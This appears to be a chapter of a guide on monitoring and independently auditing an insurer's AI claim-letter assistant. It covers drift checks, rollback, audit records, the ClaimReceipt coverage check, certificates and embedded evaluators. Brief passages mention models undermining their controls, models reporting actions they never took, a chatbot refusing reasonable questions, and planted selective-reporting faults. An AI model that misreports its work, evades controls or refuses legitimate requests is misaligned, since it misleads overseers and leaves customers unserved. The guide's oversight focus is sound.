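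The fixed set of test claims can quickly reveal a change in the assistant. If its rate of wrong payments rises from 2% to 6%, it will get about 30 of 500 test claims wrong instead of about 10, and the insurer would almost certainly notice the same day. But customers' claims change. After a flood, the assistant may receive hundreds of claims unlike any in the set, and only live letters can show how it handles them.

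Live checks are slower because people have to do them. Suppose a second handler carefully rechecks 50 random letters a week, and the insurer investigates if four or more contain an error. At the usual error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate tripled to 6%, each week's sample would have a 35% chance of triggering an investigation, so the insurer would take almost three weeks on average to detect the change. By then, it would have sent about 65 faulty letters. Checking 100 letters a week, with a suitable threshold for investigating, would shorten the delay.

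The insurer can also track signs that may appear sooner: the average payment for each kind of claim, the share of claims the assistant refers to handlers, the length of letters and how often handlers change the amount. A change in any of these doesn't prove an error, but if the average payment for burst pipes rises by £400 in a week, someone should check the exclusions.

### Complaints and overturned decisions

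Users' reports led Anthropic to investigate in 2025 and again in 2026. Both times, the company at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By April 2026, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

Policyholders are less able to notice errors than programmers, who can see when their code doesn't run. If the letter for claim 1047 offered £2,150, the customer might assume the insurer had calculated it properly. If it offered £2,950, she would have little reason to complain. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the letters are correct.

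Complaints are more useful if the insurer links each one to the version that drafted the letter and records whether the complaint changed the decision. Suppose customers complain about 1% of letters from both the old and new versions, but the insurer overturns 30% of the disputed decisions from the new version and 12% from the old one. The new version probably makes more mistakes, even though the complaint rates are the same. Complaints may arrive weeks after a letter, so the insurer should compare the versions over the same length of time after each letter was sent.

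### Returning to the manual process

The controls that Hatzesberger and Nonneman suggest for insurers include procedures for returning to a process without AI. The first choice is usually to restore the previous version of the assistant. That works if the insurer's own prompt caused the problem, but not if the supplier has changed or withdrawn the model.

A supplier may have to withdraw a model overnight. On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to disable all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). A contract that promised 60 days' notice wouldn't have kept the letters going.

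A second model, preferably from another supplier, can take over if it has already passed the same gate with its own prompts. Otherwise, handlers have to write the letters. An insurer that sends 20,000 a year sends about 80 each working day. If checking a draft takes ten minutes and writing a letter from a template takes 30, the manual process adds about 27 hours of work a day, enough for roughly four full-time handlers. An insurer that has cut those jobs may not have enough handlers left to do this. It can find out by switching the assistant off for a day and counting the letters that go out. In a longer outage, it should put urgent claims first, such as those from people who can't live in their homes.

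The insurer should decide in advance who can switch the assistant off and which events require it, such as a confirmed critical error that could affect many customers. Restoring the old version doesn't correct letters that customers have already received, so the insurer has to use its records of which version drafted each letter to find all the letters from the faulty period, recheck them and pay anyone it has underpaid.

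### Turning incidents into tests

Badagi and colleagues recommend that after an incident, the team work out which test should have caught the failure and why it didn't. The team then adds the case to the test set and, before releasing the fix, confirms that the new test fails on the faulty version. Without this check, the team might add a test that passes on both the faulty and the fixed versions.

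Suppose an update to the search leaves out the page of exclusions, and the assistant overpays several burst pipe claims. The insurer should add claim 1047 to its tests, along with other claims that depend on an exclusion and a rule-based check that the search has returned the page. If it added only claim 1047, a developer could fix that one letter with an extra sentence in the prompt.

The insurer should keep the incidents separate from the random claims it uses to estimate the error rate. The random set needs fresh claims from time to time, and the insurer should run the current version on them before using them to judge the next version.

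## Independent audits and what their conclusions can cover

By now the insurer has test results, release decisions and a log of incidents. The people who built or run the claim assistant produced nearly all of this evidence, so a supervisor or a customer's lawyer may not want to take it on trust. An audit gives outsiders a conclusion from someone who had no part in the work.

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) describes auditing as systematically gathering and evaluating evidence about an organisation and reporting the results to the people concerned. Developers can choose what to test and stop when they feel confident. An auditor has to agree the criteria in advance, collect enough evidence for another competent person to reach the same conclusion, and put that conclusion in writing. "The assistant is trustworthy" can't be a criterion, because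 two auditors could read the same evidence and disagree about it, so an auditor needs something more specific, such as "the payment matches the policy".

An insurer's internal audit department is part of the company, even if it is independent of the AI team. Mökander and colleagues accept that internal auditors get better access but still prefer external ones, because outsiders tend to distrust a company's findings about itself and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. Private audit firms also have a conflict of interest, since the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. Alternatives include a government agency, an industry body funded by members' fees, and a non-profit organisation, but Mökander and colleagues leave the choice to further research. In the meantime, the insurer's board, rather than the AI team, could appoint the auditor. A firm that sold the insurer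 its prompts shouldn't audit the letters those prompts produce.

### Three layers, and a model that belongs to someone else

Mökander and colleagues propose three audits, each with its own level of access. The last column applies them to an insurer that rents its model:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the insurer's auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the model's developer builds, tests and documents models, and who is responsible | Staff, documents and internal processes | Read what the supplier publishes or the contract entitles the insurer to see |
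| Model | Performance, robustness, and whether training data can leak out | The model itself and its training data | Test the rented model from outside |
| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how it affects people | Ordinary use of the product, sometimes with its input data | Almost everything, because the insurer owns the prompts, search, code and records |

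The results of each audit inform the others. If a model audit found that the model often misreads scanned tables, the application auditor would then check how the claim assistant handles a scanned policy schedule. Logs from the application could also help the supplier improve the model.

With a rented model, much of this exchange depends on the supplier's goodwill. The insurer's auditor can't establish what was in the training text or why the model chose a sentence, but needs only the letters, the policies and a competent claims handler to find out how many customers received the wrong amount.

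The proposal's governance audits cover only the companies that develop models, a gap that matters more to an insurer. Mökander and colleagues considered extending these audits to companies that build applications, but decided that three layers were a practical compromise. For claim letters, though, the insurer itself makes many of the important decisions, such as who may edit the prompt, how many errors the release gate allows and how many drafts each handler reviews in a day. An auditor of the claim assistant should examine these decisions too.

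Mökander and colleagues also expect ordinary access to be enough for most application audits. A trial at an insurer in Singapore tested this.

### An audit from the outputs alone

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a pilot in which specialist firms tested other organisations' generative AI applications. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, most earlier testing had focused on the safety of models rather than the reliability of whole products. The pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. The applications included a bank's tool for writing emails to wealthy clients, a hospital's summaries of medical reports and a virtual assistant for Changi Airport. The foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group,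 and that 12 had a human in the loop.

One of the organisations was a multinational insurer with a public chatbot that gives road safety advice. The chatbot searches a document of about 200 pages and answers from it. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the final answers, not the passages the search had retrieved, and the insurer didn't disclose the model's version or guardrails.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes how Verify AI tested the chatbot. Verify AI split the document into pieces and had a language model write questions about each one. A model judge compared the chatbot's answers with the text, and ordinary code checked the citations. The testers used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 on related topics that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attacks. They spent about 38 hours on the work, and the insurer spent about eight. Fees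 for commercial models came to less than £1,000.

Hallucinations were frequent, but the testers couldn't tell what the chatbot had retrieved. This made hallucinations hard to verify and made finding the cause of a failure slow and uncertain. Asking 160,000 questions did not make up for the lack of access to the retrieved text. The model judges in Ghafouri's clinical study had the same difficulty when given only the final answer. The insurer's chatbot also refused many reasonable questions, and these refusals counted as errors in the accuracy scores. The case study gives no error rates, so another insurer can't use it to estimate its own.

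An auditor who sees only the assistant's outputs can count wrong payments if the auditor can work out the right ones independently, but can't tell whether the assistant read the policy or why it missed an exclusion. An insurer's auditor should therefore ask for the intermediate records, which the insurer already owns.

The other participants reached similar conclusions. The AI Verify Foundation recommends testing intermediate steps as well as outputs, which it considers necessary for agents. Its other three recommendations are to choose which risks to test based on how the application will be used, to expect to build new test data, and to use model judges with care. Participants rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for harmful content. Most relied on data specific to the application and used human reviewers and model judges to evaluate the answers. The pilot set out to collect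 good practice, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the 17 applications were.

A follow-up programme, the Sandbox, has brought the total to 30 applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists the 13 newest, which include a legal research tool and a hospital's clinical guidance chatbot, but none from an insurer. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, organisations choose their tester through commercial discussions, and the two produce a case study within three months. Taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval.

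Singapore has also begun to accredit testing firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months and means a firm is competent to run particular tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of the systems a firm has tested, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to those systems. An insurer can use accreditation to shortlist auditors, but it still has to check what they tested.

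### Reconstructing one letter

Suppose the customer in claim 1047 disputes her payment a year later. An auditor who wants to know how the insurer arrived at £2,550 needs these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Application version, the supplier's dated model version and all settings | Whether that combination had passed the release gate |
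| Prompt | The full text that the model received | Whether someone had changed the approved instructions |
| Documents | The retrieved passages themselves, with policy number and edition | Whether the page of exclusions reached the model |
| Actions | Each tool call, its result and the time | Whether the assistant opened the right policy before drafting |
| Drafts | Every raw reply, including discarded ones | Whether anyone kept redrafting until the amount looked right |
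| Review | The handler's name, changes and reasons | Who changed £2,950 to £2,550, and why |
| Final text | The letter as the customer received it | Whether it matches the approved version |

The log should store the retrieved passages rather than links to them. A link would lead to the current policy wording, which may have changed since the insurer sent the letter. These records will contain personal details, such as the claimant's stay in hospital, so the insurer also needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them.

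Financial auditors often check a calculation or control by carrying it out again, which they call re-performance. This works well for an insurance premium calculator, which always returns the same figure for the same inputs. It is harder to do for a claim letter drafted by a generative model, because the text can change from one run to the next and the supplier may have retired the model by the time of the audit.

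An auditor who reruns claim 1047 can't prove the stored record true by getting £2,550 again, or false by getting £2,950. The auditor can still re-perform every step around the model. Given the stored draft, ordinary code will extract the same payment, apply the same rules and produce the same verdicts as it did a year ago. A claims handler can also work out the payment again from the original policy.

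How the current assistant behaves is a separate question, which the auditor can answer with fresh runs. If three of ten new drafts for claim 1047 offer £2,950, the assistant is unstable even though this customer received the right amount. The auditor should write some of the new claims personally, so that the developers can't have tuned the prompt to them.

### Missing and selective records

All of this assumes that the insurer has handed over every record. An AI team could delete its 20 worst letters, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the rest. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes software that can detect such omissions. The paper distinguishes two properties that evidence needs. Evidence is sufficient if someone can recompute a reported result from it, and it has coverage if it includes every case that it should.

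They define sufficiency precisely. Take any two complete runs of a system, $a$ and $b$. Write $K(a)$ for the records that the company kept of run $a$, and $t(a)$ for the truth about some point in that run. The records are sufficient for that point if, for every such pair,

$$t(a) \neq t(b) \;\Rightarrow\; K(a) \neq K(b)$$

Records can settle a question about a run only if runs that differ on that point leave different records. Suppose the insurer keeps only the final letters. In one run the assistant reads the policy and offers £2,550, and in another it guesses the same figure. Both runs produce the same letter, so no later analysis of the letter can establish whether the assistant read the policy.

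To check that an audit covers every planned run, the list of runs must exist before anyone knows the results. In ClaimReceipt, the operator first signs this list. Each run must then end with a signed receipt, linked to the previous one so that later alterations can be detected. The software checks the receipts against the list and returns a verdict of pass, invalid or inconclusive on each point.

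Zhu and Chang tried this on simulated sales of hotel rooms between AI buyers and sellers, using 1,392 records imported from an earlier study. The software reproduced every step exactly for 600 scripted records. For the other 792, which came mostly from experiments with language models, it started from the recorded offer and reproduced everything that followed, without having a model generate the text again. An auditor can likewise start from a recorded claim letter and reproduce the steps that followed it.

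The software also gave the expected verdict on all 11 planted faults, including selective reporting and a retry that concealed an earlier attempt. It raised no false alarms on eight harmless variations.

The most relevant test for an auditor used 30 new transactions, which the researchers had listed in advance. The coverage check passed with all 30 receipts. When the researchers removed the last receipt, the software returned "inconclusive" for coverage and for the accounts that depended on it, because the list still had 30 entries. A check for tampering would have found nothing, since the remaining 29 receipts were valid and formed an unbroken chain. Keeping the receipts added 0.021% to the time the model took and 9.9 KB of storage per transaction. At that size, 20,000 claim letters a year would need about 200 MB, plus space for the policy documents.

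An insurer already has a suitable list, because its claims register numbers each claim before the assistant processes it. Every claim should result in a letter, a referral to a handler or a recorded failure. If the register contains 5,112 claims and the assistant's log records an outcome for only 5,090, the auditor should ask about the other 22.

This method can't detect a claim that never reached the register, such as one from a customer turned away on the phone. It also can't show that the plumber's invoice is genuine. In the trial, one operator held all the signing keys, whereas an insurer would need an outsider to hold some of them. Zhu and Chang designed the faults themselves for one hotel simulation. The method found all 11, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%. They fairly describe the result as a check that the software follows its specification.

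They also had a language model read the specification and predict the verdicts on the 11 faults, and it got three right. This was an informal test of one model, but an insurer could similarly give its criteria to a second auditor before an audit and see whether the two auditors would reach the same verdicts.

### What a certificate or an accountant's report attests

Insurers and their suppliers may offer a certificate instead of test results. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) summarises the standard's requirements as setting up, running, maintaining and continually improving a management system for AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets rules for the bodies that issue the certificates, including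 rules on impartiality, staff competence, how long an audit should take, and surveillance after certification.

A certificate is therefore evidence that an outside body examined how a company manages its AI, but not that the letters are correct. An insurer could have a written procedure that allows critical errors in 6% of letters, follow it, and keep its certificate. A separate standard may eventually help auditors assess the outputs. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and simulated attacks for generative AI.

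Accountants offer assurance on many subjects besides financial statements. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains two levels they can give in the United States. An examination aims for reasonable assurance that the subject, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement. A review aims for limited assurance about whether the subject needs any material modification, and the accountant may collect less evidence for it. An insurer that receives such a report should check which level it gives.

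Accountants also issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports on companies that run systems for others. A SOC 2 report deals with controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. If the supplier of the claim assistant's model has one, it may help the insurer decide whether to send customers' data to that supplier, but it won't show how often the model overlooks a pipe exclusion.

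Accountants still lack a comprehensive framework for AI, so someone has to choose the criteria for each engagement. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, calls this "scope negotiation" in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. The insurer could use this negotiation to get an easy result, for example by leaving out payment amounts. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, expects engagements at AI developers to examine how well the system works, and those at companies that use AI to focus more on governance. Only an audit at the insurer can establish whether customers received the right payment, so focusing that audit on governance would leave out the most important question about claim letters.

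### The case for process evidence

People who favour process audits can reasonably reply that a test of 628 letters covers only the versions that wrote them. The supplier may replace the model next month, but the insurer's procedure for testing replacements will still apply. Mökander and colleagues recommend continuous audits of applications partly because the results of a single test soon go out of date.

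The reply is right, but its strength depends on the procedure. The insurer's release gate allows at most two critical errors in 628 random claims, so a version with an error rate of 1% would rarely pass. An auditor who confirms that the insurer ran this gate before each of its last six changes, and held back the version that failed, has good reason to expect the insurer to treat the seventh change the same way. If the procedure is only that "the team evaluates new versions", the auditor learns almost nothing about the letters by confirming that the team followed it.

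The most useful process evidence is largely a record of earlier output tests and what the insurer did about the results. The auditor should examine both the gate and a fresh sample of letters. The sample can also reveal a fault that got through the gate, for example because the test set left out a kind of claim.

### Audits of the model developers

Outside scrutiny of the companies that build the largest models has grown quickly in 2026. An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Two developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

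On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Independence will need careful rules with that much money involved, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

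METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence, much as investors rely on a financial auditor whose working papers they never see.

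OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research can still publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An insurer should give its own auditor the same right.

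None of these evaluators examines household claims, but their reports may still help an application auditor decide what to test. If evaluators found that a model sometimes reports actions it hasn't taken, the auditor would compare every "we have sent your payment" with the payment log. The insurer can also use the reports when choosing a supplier. The auditor still has to check just as many letters, because the insurer's search can give last year's policy to a model that has passed every safety evaluation.

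### Two conclusions about the claim letters

Suppose an auditor has finished work on the claim assistant. With invented figures, a supportable conclusion might read:

> The claims register lists 5,112 household claims for September to November 2026. Of these, 4,987 ended in a letter that the assistant had drafted and a handler had approved, and 125 went to a handler without a draft. We drew 628 of the letters at random and compared them with the original claims and policies. Two contained a critical error, as defined in Appendix A. We conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the letters sent in this period contained a critical error that our reviewers could recognise. All the letters came from application version 2.3 and one dated version of the model. We give no conclusion on later versions, or on whether the insurer treats different groups of customers equally.

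The totals show that the auditor looked for missing letters, and the auditor mentions the reviewers because they may have missed errors. The conclusion covers letters after the handlers corrected them, so the insurer couldn't use it to justify removing the handlers. For that, the auditor would have to sample the assistant's uncorrected drafts.

If the auditor had also examined the release gate, they could have reported that the insurer ran it before every change in the period and followed the result each time. That would give a supervisor some reason for confidence in the next version, though it would not guarantee that version's error rate.

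From the same evidence, this conclusion would be too broad:

> The claim assistant is accurate, fair and compliant. Certified processes and effective human oversight ensure that customers will continue to receive correct decisions.

The conclusion uses "accurate" without defining it or giving an error rate, and two customers in the sample received letters with critical errors. It also uses "compliant" without naming a law. To support "fair", the auditor would have needed to compare groups of customers, and to support "effective", to measure how many faulty drafts the handlers catch. The auditor did neither. "Will continue" is also unsupported, because the supplier could replace the model the day after the auditor signs.
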